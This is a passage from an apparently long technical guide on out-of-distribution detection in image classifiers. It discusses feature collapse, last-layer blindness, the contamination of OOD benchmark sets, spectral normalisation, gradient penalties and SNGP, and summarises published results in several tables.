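Suppose a single feature is 1 and 3 for two cats, and 7 and 9 for two dogs. Each animal is 1 away from its class average, so the numerator is 1. The overall average is 5, and the squared distances from it are 16, 4, 4 and 16, so the denominator is their mean, 10. The within-class share is 1/10, or 10%. A share near zero means that the ID features have collapsed onto their class averages. Measuring the share requires labels but hardly any extra computation.

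### Singular values of the last layer

The singular values of W give the number of blind or nearly blind directions without any data. But that number is about the same whether S works well or badly, so it is of little use without an OOD input.

Let δ be the difference between an OOD input's features and the average ID features of its predicted class. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the unit directions with non-zero singular values. The share of the difference that can affect the logits is

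‖Vᵀδ‖² / ‖δ‖²

With ten classes and 512 features, the share for a random difference averages about 2%. A share far below that suggests last-layer blindness. A larger share shows that the logits change, but S can still stay the same.

### Features outside the class subspace

An input's remainder is what is left of its features after subtracting the overall ID average and removing the part along the C − 1 directions with the largest eigenvalues. Computing the remainder's length takes one matrix multiplication per input.

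The operator can treat this length as a score and compute how often a random OOD input has a longer remainder than a random ID input. A result near 50% means that the remainder's length does not help distinguish OOD inputs from ID inputs. If the result is well above 50% but S performs badly, the features still contain a difference that S does not capture. Some OOD inputs have longer feature vectors overall, so the comparison is worth repeating with the remainder's length divided by the length of the full feature vector.

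The η of Yang and colleagues is the largest singular value of W restricted to directions outside the class subspace. If η is tiny compared with the largest singular value of W, the part of a feature vector outside that subspace has almost no effect on the logits.

### Overlap of feature densities

A fitted density uses all the feature directions at once. The simplest version fits a Gaussian around the mean of each class's training features, with one covariance shared by all classes. The operator then computes the density for held-out ID images and OOD images, and plots both as histograms with the same bins.

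Adding the smaller of the two shares from each bin gives the overlap. If the ID shares are 10%, 30% and 60% and the OOD shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the overlap is 10% + 30% + 10% = 50%. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, even the best rule based on these bins would misclassify 25% of the inputs, which is half the overlap.

If the overlap is small but S performs poorly, the last layer or the score has lost the difference. A large overlap can mean the features have collapsed or the density gives too much weight to irrelevant directions. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD features and test it on images it hasn't seen. They call it an oracle because a real detector would not have labelled OOD data.

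If the oracle succeeds, the features still contain the difference. If it fails, the features may have collapsed, but it can also fail when they haven't. Suppose three class points form an equilateral triangle and every OOD input lands at its centre. A linear classifier ranks inputs along one direction, and at most two of the three class points can score higher than the centre, so its AUROC is at most 67%. Distance from the centre would separate the inputs perfectly. Another score can therefore have a lower error than the "irreducible error" that Li and colleagues calculate from their oracle.

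### The audit of eight datasets

Yang and colleagues published these geometric measurements for their eight single-domain ResNet-50 networks in March 2026. The AUROCs below, in per cent, are for images from other domains, averaged over five splits that hold out different classes.

| Dataset | Training classes | Rank ratio | Within-class share | AUROC, S | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
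| Colon tissue | 6 | 0.86 | 0.9% | 87 | 96 |
| Clothing | 7 | 0.88 | 2.8% | 96 | 98 |
| Food | 67 | 0.97 | 2.0% | 76 | 84 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 1.06 | 7.2% | 71 | 99 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 1.13 | 65.1% | 88 | 86 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 1.15 | 6.5% | 90 | 97 |
| Garbage | 6 | 13.2 | 77.2% | 88 | 95 |
| Rock | 5 | 61.6 | 89.5% | 68 | 85 |

Six of the networks have a rank ratio between 0.86 and 1.15, which Yang and colleagues classify as severe collapse. The within-class share of the variance is worth computing as well, because the rank ratio can be close to 1 even when the features have not shrunk to class points. This happened with the Yoga network, where 65% of the variance lies within classes.

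Neither measurement predicts how well S works. Rock is the least collapsed by both measures, yet S performs worst on it. Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation between the rank ratio and the AUROC of S is −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few datasets. A low rank ratio is therefore a reason to test further, but it is not evidence that S fails.

Yang and colleagues attribute the high ranks of Rock and Garbage to the visual variety within their classes. Shorter training may also explain the high ranks, because neural collapse takes prolonged training. Rock, Yoga and Garbage have the fewest training images, between 1,245 and 2,310, and the highest within-class shares. With the settings in the paper, the Rock network received about 1,500 weight updates, compared with about 127,000 for the kidney network.

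The Food network shows why the checks should use held-out images. Its within-class share is only 2%, but that figure probably describes training features, since the paper lists the number of training images beside each share. The network classified just 53% of test images correctly, so many test images must lie far from the average of their true class.

OOD inputs had the larger average remainder in 38 of the 40 splits, which suggests that the features often contain a signal that barely affects the logits. The clearest case is the kidney network, where the Mahalanobis score reaches 99% with the same features that give S only 71%. However, a larger average remainder doesn't guarantee good separation, because a few extreme inputs can raise it.

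### Choosing the OOD sets

A test should include near and far OOD sets, because S can do well on one kind and badly on the other. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues use SSB-hard and NINCO as near sets, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures and OpenImage-O as far sets.

Many supposedly OOD images contain objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. They found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist.

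Such images limit the AUROC a detector can reach. A perfect detector would treat the 41.6% of SSB-hard images that contain familiar objects as ID and rank them above half of the ID images on average, so its AUROC would be 58.4% × 100% + 41.6% × 50%, or about 79%. These images can also distort comparisons between scores. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them from Places, FPR95 improved by 26 points for the Mahalanobis score but only by 20 for softmax confidence.

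They built NINCO to avoid this problem and checked each of its 5,879 images by hand. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated alternative, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. For a private dataset, looking through a few hundred OOD images takes an afternoon and can change the conclusion of the test.

NINCO also groups its images into 64 classes, so failures can be checked class by class as well as on average. With a transformer pretrained on a larger dataset, S accepted 37% of the OOD images on average at the usual threshold. It accepted no images from some classes, but it accepted 97% of the chicken quesadillas and 97% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the ImageNet classes burrito and sea lion.

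If fog, new cameras or other conditions will change the images a system receives without changing their correct labels, the test should count such images as ID. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs to the ImageNet test images. This lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 76% to 61% on near OOD and from 85% to 72% on far OOD. A detector that passes the ordinary test may raise many false alarms after deployment, including on images that the classifier still labels correctly.

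### Simple synthetic images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also recommend testing with images that no detector should accept, such as noise and plain black, white or grey squares. They provide 17 such tests of 400 images each and suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. A broken or covered camera can produce images like these.

A score that works well on photographs can still fail these tests. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while softmax confidence accepted none. The Mahalanobis score failed two or more of the 17 tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. The tests take minutes to run, so anyone who replaces S with a feature-based score should repeat them.

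### Training runs and tuning

Results also vary between training runs. In the audit, the AUROC of S on Garbage averaged 88% across the five splits, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so a single split could have made the score look excellent or poor. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks for each of their smaller benchmarks. When two scores use the same trained networks, the difference between them on each network is the useful number, because much of the variation affects both.

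Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier researchers chose settings using the same OOD images on which they later reported results. Their own benchmark reserves separate OOD images for tuning, which for CIFAR-10 are 1,000 images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test sets. At temperature 1, S has no setting to tune, but choosing a training checkpoint or choosing between S and another score is also tuning and should not use the final test sets.

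### Standing on OpenOOD v1.5

The table gives the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, in per cent.

| ID set and network | Near, softmax | Near, S | Far, softmax | Far, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
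| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 85.2 | 89.5 |

S is better than softmax confidence on far OOD in all four rows, by 0.5 to 4.2 points. On near OOD it is worse in three of the four rows, by less than a point each time. On CIFAR-10 both differences are no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

Other scores that need no retraining can outperform S. On ImageNet, ASH, which sets small activations to zero before computing the logits, reached 78.2% on near OOD and 95.7% on far OOD. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the nearest training features reached 90.6% and 93.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best everywhere, and ASH reached only 75.3% and 78.5% on CIFAR-10.

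### Convolutional networks and transformers

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares scores on three convolutional networks and two transformers. S had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence on all the convolutional networks, by 2.1 to 3.2 points. Its AUROC was lower on the transformers, by 0.6 points on ViT-B/16 and 1.0 on Swin-B, although its FPR95 was about seven points better on both. The average AUROC over the five networks was 79.2% for softmax confidence, 80.6% for S, 81.0% for the largest logit and 83.6% for an improved Mahalanobis score.

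But architecture alone doesn't determine how S compares with softmax confidence. For ViT-B/16, Gursoy and Mansard found S 9 points behind. Bitterwolf and colleagues found it 5 points ahead on versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes. The two studies used different OOD sets, and their networks may have been trained differently. The table, with figures in per cent, shows how much training can matter on NINCO. DeiT3 is another transformer.

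| Network | Pretraining | FPR95, softmax → S | AUROC, softmax → S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 51.9 → 36.9 | 87.2 → 92.7 |
| ViT-B | None | 69.5 → 68.1 | 81.4 → 84.2 |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet-21k | 61.8 → 56.3 | 81.1 → 74.9 |
| DeiT3-B | None | 67.3 → 87.6 | 81.7 → 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 47.2 → 43.3 | 87.9 → 85.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 64.7 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 64.6 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.4 → 77.9 | 81.5 → 81.2 |

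S had a better FPR95 than softmax confidence on eight of nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but a worse one on 11 of 12 trained only on ImageNet. The ConvNeXt-B without pretraining classifies 84% of ImageNet images correctly, yet S accepts 89% of the OOD images, so accuracy doesn't indicate whether S will work. Someone downloading a trained network has to test S on those exact weights and check that it beats softmax confidence.

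### The "wrong questions" objection

Li and colleagues argue that better test sets and scores can't fix the basic approach. Scores from logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label applies, and scores from features measure whether the features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the input came from another distribution.

In one of their experiments, they trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

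They also tested familiar images that contain several ImageNet objects, so more than one label is correct. The AUROC for separating these from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%, because label uncertainty was high for both. Performance improved slowly with network size. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points below 100%.

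Some of Li and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. Logit scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues note that images in this class often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues also report that a language model trained on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model's high confidence may have been justified.

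The objection also applies to density models, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Suppose ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true ID density ranks inputs by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model of the ID data, centred far to the left, is a better detector. It assigns higher density to smaller numbers and reaches 92%, the best possible result.

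In the same example, though, the wrong model has the higher AUROC only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 8%, while that of the true density would still be 86%. No score can be best for every kind of OOD input, so a detector built without OOD examples has to rely on a substitute question. The substitute is useful if it usually gives the right answer, as it did for S on NINCO with the pretrained ViT-B.

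The objection does show that a good benchmark result is not a general guarantee. A test that used only house numbers would have missed the dogs. For someone deploying S, this is a reason to test it on the unfamiliar inputs that would do the most harm if accepted, especially those that resemble a training class.

### Telling the causes apart

The right remedy depends on where the difference between ID and OOD inputs disappears. If the inputs still differ in the features, the remedy is to change the last layer ("Choosing the loss and the last layer") or compute a different score ("Using the features when the logits have lost the signal"). If they no longer differ there, the network needs retraining, either with constraints that keep inputs apart ("Keeping inputs apart during training with residual connections, spectral normalisation and gradient penalties") or with OOD examples ("Training the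 score directly with outlier examples").

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that tells causes apart |
|---|---|---|
| S fails, but a feature density separates the inputs | Last-layer blindness, or S merging different logits | Train a small classifier on the logits to tell ID from OOD. If it succeeds, the fault lies in S; if it fails, suspect the last layer |
| S and the density fail, but the oracle succeeds | The density gives weight to irrelevant directions | Test the oracle on a second OOD set to see whether the useful directions are the same |
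| S, the density and the oracle all fail | Feature collapse, or OOD images that contain familiar objects | Inspect the OOD images, then repeat the tests on earlier layers and on another network's features |
| The rank ratio is near 1 and the within-class share is small, but S works | Neural collapse that does no harm | Confirm that OOD features lie away from the class averages, including for near OOD |
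| S flags many familiar inputs | Ambiguous images, or a change such as a new camera | Compare scores before and after the change, and look at the flagged images |
| AUROC is far below 50% | Reversed sign, or larger logits on OOD inputs | Check whether the software returns energy or S, then compare the largest logits |
| Results differ widely between runs | Chance in training, or different held-out classes | Retrain with new random weights while keeping the classes and test images fixed |

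## Keeping inputs apart during training with residual connections, spectral normalisation and gradient penalties

Fixing collapsed features may require retraining the body of the network. One way to do this without OOD examples is to limit how much the body can shrink the distance between two inputs. Residual connections help by adding a layer's input to its output, spectral normalisation caps the size of the weight matrices, and a gradient penalty adds a term to the loss.

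All of these act on the features h(x), so S benefits only if the last layer passes the preserved differences on.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A map h is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The left side, called sensitivity, rules out feature collapse because inputs that are 10 apart must have features at least 10 L₁ apart. The right side, called smoothness, stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features, which helps a network generalise to new images. Smoothness alone does not prevent collapse because, as van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, a function that gives every input the same output satisfies the right side for any L₂.

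An ordinary image classifier can't satisfy the left side for every possible image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a ResNet-18 has 512 features. No continuous map can keep all the points of a 3,072-dimensional region distinct in a 512-dimensional space, by the topological theorem of invariance of domain, so some different images must have the same features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) therefore states the condition for the data manifold, the much smaller set on which realistic inputs lie. OOD inputs such as noise may lie outside it.

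### Why a residual block preserves distances

A residual block outputs x + g(x), where the branch g is usually a few layers. Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant a below 1, meaning ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ is never more than a‖x − x′‖. The block then multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − a and at most 1 + a.

To prove this, let d = x − x′ and e = g(x) − g(x′). The two outputs differ by d + e, and the triangle inequality gives

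‖d‖ − ‖e‖ ≤ ‖d + e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + ‖e‖

Since ‖e‖ is at most a‖d‖, it follows that

(1 − a)‖d‖ ≤ ‖d + e‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖d‖

The branch can cancel part of the difference between two inputs, but never all of it. The factors multiply across successive blocks. The table shows the result for 12 blocks, the number in the Wide-ResNet used in the CIFAR experiments.

| Lipschitz constant of each branch | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
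|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 |

With a constant of 0.9, the guarantee still holds, but it allows two images' features to be a trillion times closer together than their pixels, which is too close for any detector to use. These are worst cases, in which every block cancels as much of the same difference as it can. The proposition in the paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues also allows a constant of 1, where the lower factor is zero and the guarantee no longer keeps inputs apart. For example, if g(x) = −x, the block outputs zero for every input.

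The proof depends on the residual connection. A layer without one can erase a direction if the weights applied to it shrink to zero, which weight decay encourages. A residual block with zero weights in g passes the direction through unchanged, so g has to learn to output −x along that direction to erase it. Residual connections may therefore reduce collapse even when nothing limits the Lipschitz constant of g.

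### Spectral normalisation

A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant and applies ReLU therefore has a Lipschitz constant no greater than the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. Spectral normalisation limits this norm to a chosen bound c. After each training step, it estimates the norm as λ and multiplies W by c/λ if λ exceeds c.

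Computing the exact singular values of every matrix at every step would be slow, so training code estimates λ by power iteration:

1. Take a vector u of length 1, multiply it by the transpose of W, and rescale the result to length 1. Call this v.
2. Multiply v by W. The length of the result is the estimate λ.
3. Rescale that result to length 1 and keep it as u for the next training step.

Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. If W stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and u starts halfway between them, the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 3.00 after two. Liu, Lin and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient, presumably because the weights change little between steps. The estimate can't exceed the true norm, so the true norm can end up slightly above c.

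A small bound c shrinks the residual branches towards zero, so the blocks barely change their inputs and accuracy suffers, but if c is too large, the distance guarantee no longer holds. Liu, Lin and colleagues recommend trying 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest value that preserves the original network's accuracy.

### Gradient penalties and DUQ

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a gradient penalty in DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the distance-based classifier for which they described feature collapse. DUQ has no softmax. Each class has a centre, which follows the average features of that class during training, and an output K_k(x) that equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. The largest output serves as the detection score. The penalty, with a weight λ, is

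λ (‖∇ₓ(K_1(x) + … + K_K(x))‖² − 1)²

The gradient measures how quickly the sum of the outputs changes as the pixels change. This penalty is two-sided, meaning it discourages gradients shorter than 1 as well as longer ones. A one-sided penalty discourages only the longer ones, so it enforces smoothness without sensitivity. On two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, DUQ with the one-sided penalty was confident in some regions far from the data, much as it was with no penalty. With the two-sided penalty, it was confident only near the data.

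Even the two-sided penalty does not guarantee sensitivity, because a function can be flat in every direction perpendicular to its gradient. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty, yet its value does not depend on x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their explanation of why the penalty works is speculative.

A suitable weight λ depends on the data. A weight of 0.5 worked well for DUQ with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With pictures of clothing as the ID set and handwritten digits as the OOD set, a weight of 0.05 raised AUROC from 94.8% to 95.5%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 93.2%. Valdenegro-Toro advises tuning the weight by cross-validation. Tuning for accuracy would favour having no penalty, because accuracy tends to fall as the weight increases. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues instead chose the weight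 at which the detection score best separated correctly classified validation images from misclassified ones, which requires no OOD data.

The penalty also adds a lot of computation, since training has to differentiate the gradient itself. An epoch of DUQ took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 seconds without it. Liu, Lin and colleagues add that it works poorly with residual networks, because a block x + g(x) can meet the target of 1 by making g close to zero, so that the block does almost nothing.

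*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on two larger datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It attributes this to the gradient penalty and uses spectral normalisation instead. DUQ's loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, may also be at fault, since Mukhoti and colleagues report that it did not converge on CIFAR-100. However, Liu, Lin and colleagues did train DUQ on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

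### SNGP and the last layer

Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation for this purpose in SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which also replaces the linear last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. They argue that a network needs both hidden layers that preserve distances between inputs and a last layer that responds to those distances.

In a follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) show on the two moons dataset that a network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary last layer remains highly confident far from the training data. A network with a Gaussian process last layer but no spectral normalisation is also overconfident in places, because its hidden layers map some OOD points close to training points.

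Computing S from an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation therefore leaves out SNGP's other component, the Gaussian process output layer. The classifier's last layer still has its blind directions, however well the earlier layers preserve distances. Preserving distances can also make S less reliable far from the training data, because distant features tend to produce larger logits.

### Where the guarantee lapses

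The proof for residual blocks rarely applies to trained image classifiers. One reason is that the per-layer bounds used in practice are too large. Mukhoti and colleagues chose a bound of 3 by cross-validation for a ResNet-18 on Dirty-MNIST, and Liu, Lin and colleagues used 6 for their Wide-ResNet. Each residual branch in these networks contains two convolutions, so its Lipschitz constant can be as high as 9 in the first network and 36 in the second. At those values the lower factor, 1 − a, is negative, so the inequality no longer rules out collapse.

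Batch normalisation further weakens the link between the weights and the Lipschitz constant, because it divides each channel by its standard deviation and can therefore greatly amplify a channel that varies little. Liu, Lin and colleagues suspect that this is partly why convolutional networks need loose bounds. They also note that the usual method does not precisely control the spectral norm of a convolution. Hofman and colleagues, whose software library includes a method of this kind, describe the resulting features only as "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

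For the language model BERT, Liu, Lin and colleagues applied a bound of 0.95 only to one dense layer after the transformer, because they had found that the pretrained transformer already preserved distances well and that further regularisation could harm it. That dense layer has no residual connection, so the bound ensures smoothness but not sensitivity.

Downsampling can also erase differences between inputs. ResNets reduce the height and width of their internal images at several points, and the residual connection has to shrink its copy to match. The standard version keeps the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 patch and ignores the other three. Mukhoti and colleagues average the patch instead, so every pixel has some effect. Averaging still loses information, since a patch with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 has the same average as one with 0, 2, 0, 2. They also replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies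 negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so differences between negative values shrink but do not vanish.

Even a perfect guarantee would apply to distances between pixel values, which are not the same as differences in meaning. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. Changing every value in an 8 × 8 patch by 0.3 moves it by only 4.2, although the patch could cover an animal's head. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that the condition usually preserves meaningful distances, because smoothness limits how much meaningless pixel changes affect the network's representation. But sensitivity is defined using the same pixel distance, so it also makes the network retain brightness changes unrelated to the object.

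### The ablation of Mukhoti and colleagues

The theory can't settle whether spectral normalisation improves S, so the question needs experiments. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet and a VGG-16, an older convolutional network without residual connections, 25 times each with and without spectral normalisation. They computed S and a feature density from the same networks. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent, first without and then with normalisation. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

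| Network and training set | OOD set | S, without → with | Feature density, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.56 → 94.31 | 96.08 → 97.86 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.89 → 89.78 | 90.94 → 91.34 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.11 → 88.96 | 90.62 → 91.07 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.00 → 86.41 | 87.54 → 87.53 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.33 → 82.49 | 78.13 → 83.13 |
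| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 84.24 → 86.28 | 89.25 → 89.62 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.91 → 82.15 | 86.55 → 86.37 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.82 → 83.07 | 86.78 → 86.63 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.70 → 77.76 | 75.65 → 75.99 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 74.68 → 74.86 | 74.32 → 74.06 |

S improved greatly in only one setting. With a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, its AUROC rose by 8.4 points, far more than the reported margins of ±0.6 and ±0.4. With the same network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on house numbers fell by 0.25 points, which is within the margins. On the near-OOD sets, the Wide-ResNets gained about one point each.

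VGG-16's results hardly changed, apart from a two-point gain on SVHN with margins of ±1.0 and ±0.5. This fits the theory, because spectral normalisation without residual connections enforces only smoothness.

### Why S improved so much in one setting

The feature density separated house numbers from CIFAR-100 photographs equally well without spectral normalisation (87.54%) and with it (87.53%). This contradicts the explanation that spectral normalisation repaired feature collapse in the CIFAR-100 network. The features of the network without normalisation already contained much of the difference, but S did not reflect it. On Tiny ImageNet, the density improved by five points, but S gained only 1.2.

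Normalisation must have changed how differences in the features reached the logits. It affected more than the logits' overall level, because the AUROC of softmax entropy, which does not depend on that level, rose almost as much, from 77.4% to 85.4%. Smoothness may have stopped the network from amplifying the sharp, high-contrast strokes of house numbers into confident predictions. But VGG-16 had the same kind of normalisation and gained nothing on this pair, which counts against that explanation unless its weights were already below the bound.

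The changes to the architecture may also have contributed. Mukhoti and colleagues include leaky ReLU and averaging in the residual connections in their method, but their ablation lists only residual connections and spectral normalisation, so the normalised Wide-ResNets may also have differed from the others in these two respects. VGG-16 has no residual connections where averaging could be added, which would fit its lack of improvement. But neither explanation accounts for the result on CIFAR-10, where the same changes did not help S detect house numbers.

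The unnormalised Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 was also the worst of four networks at this task. Without spectral normalisation, S reached 78.0% on the Wide-ResNet, 82.1% on a ResNet-50, 82.8% on a ResNet-110 and 87.1% on a DenseNet-121. Even with normalisation, the Wide-ResNet remained slightly behind the unnormalised DenseNet. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, the unnormalised Wide-ResNet was the best of the four. The paper doesn't report S for normalised versions of the other three networks, so it is unclear whether normalisation would have improved them.

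### The opposite pattern in the SNGP experiments

The experiments of Liu, Lin and colleagues contain a second test of S, although they do not present it as one. With K classes, their detection score is

u(x) = K / (K + exp S(x))

This falls as S rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as energy does. Their comparison includes Wide-ResNets with an ordinary last layer, with and without spectral normalisation. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Higher is better, but unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how many OOD inputs the test contains.

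| Training set | OOD set | S, no normalisation | S, spectral normalisation | Full SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 78.1 | 97.4 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.5 | 85.9 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 88.2 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 80.1 |

Here the large improvement is on CIFAR-10, with none on CIFAR-100, the reverse of what Mukhoti and colleagues found with the same architecture. The 78.1% in the first row is suspiciously low. SVHN has about 26,000 test images and CIFAR-10 has 10,000, so guessing would score about 72% if the OOD images count as positives. An ensemble of ten such networks scored 96.4%, and the unnormalised Wide-ResNets of Mukhoti and colleagues had an AUROC of 94.6% on the same pair. Either something in the training made this baseline unusually poor, or the figure is wrong.

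In both papers, spectral normalisation produced a large gain only where the ordinary network performed unusually badly. Elsewhere it changed S on Wide-ResNets by −0.3 to 2.4 points. It may be more useful for protecting against an occasional bad result than for improving a network on which S already works. The bad results persisted across many runs, so retraining the same network with new random weights would probably not have fixed them.

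Replacing the last layer as well helped more consistently. Full SNGP outperformed the normalised network with an ordinary last layer by 1.6 points in the first row and by 4.4 to 5.6 points in the others. This fits the ablation evidence that much of the signal is lost after the features are computed.

### Residual connections or the Lipschitz bound

Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that residual connections matter more than spectral normalisation. For most dataset pairs, normalisation changed the feature density of their Wide-ResNets much less than switching from VGG-16 to a Wide-ResNet did. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of residual connections, because the two networks differ in other ways. The Wide-ResNet also classified CIFAR-100 more accurately (80% against 73%).

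Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, separated the effects of residual connections and a Lipschitz bound by training networks with neither, with residual connections alone, and with both. They ran each experiment five times. The constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Detection improved on simpler tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images.

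Networks that retained more of the input under these constraints also classified shifted images less accurately. For example, a network trained on ordinary handwritten digits does not need colour to classify them, and forcing it to represent colour made it worse at reading coloured digits. Using the constraints to improve detection may therefore make the classifier less accurate under new lighting or with a new camera.

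Charpentier and colleagues tested two output layers that take the features directly as input, one based on a density and one on a Gaussian process, but did not test S. Their result on CIFAR-100 therefore doesn't contradict the 8.4-point gain in the ablation. It is consistent with the ablation's result for the feature density, which did not improve on SVHN either.

They also found that the data used for pretraining can matter more than these constraints. With a ResNet-50 and the Gaussian process, pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the average detection result over five OOD sets from 81.7% to 90.2% and accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%. A network pretrained on more varied images is therefore worth trying before a Lipschitz bound if the starting weights can be chosen.

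*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) examined DUQ, SNGP and related methods on image classification and on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. For some of the techniques, the paper found only a weak correlation between regularisation strength and detection performance. Stronger regularisation should improve detection if it works for the reason its inventors give.

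Postels and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well the uncertainty tracks the model's errors, under gradual changes such as increasing image corruption. Many of the methods detected OOD inputs well but were poorly calibrated under these changes. A network that keeps inputs apart can detect that an image has changed without indicating whether its prediction is still right.

Other researchers try to prevent collapse by making the features retain information about the input, regardless of the distance between inputs. One approach adds a second network trained to reconstruct the image from the features. When Charpentier and colleagues tested this, some features still collapsed completely, and the small gains in detection on simple tasks did not extend to CIFAR-100.

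Spectral normalisation adds little enough computation to be worth trying when someone is already training a residual network. In the ablation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.0% with or without it, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 81.0% with it and 80.3% without. The fair test is to train the same architecture several times with and without it and compare S on the OOD inputs the operator expects. For a network without residual connections, neither the theory nor the VGG-16 results give much reason to expect an improvement.

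### Reading an earlier layer instead of retraining

Retraining is not always possible, for example when the operator has downloaded a large network and lacks its training data. Even if the final features have collapsed, an earlier layer may still keep unfamiliar inputs apart. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, choose such a layer and attach a new output layer to it, without changing the network's weights. The procedure needs labelled ID images but no OOD examples:

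1. For each layer, compute the within-class share of the variance and the accuracy of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average.
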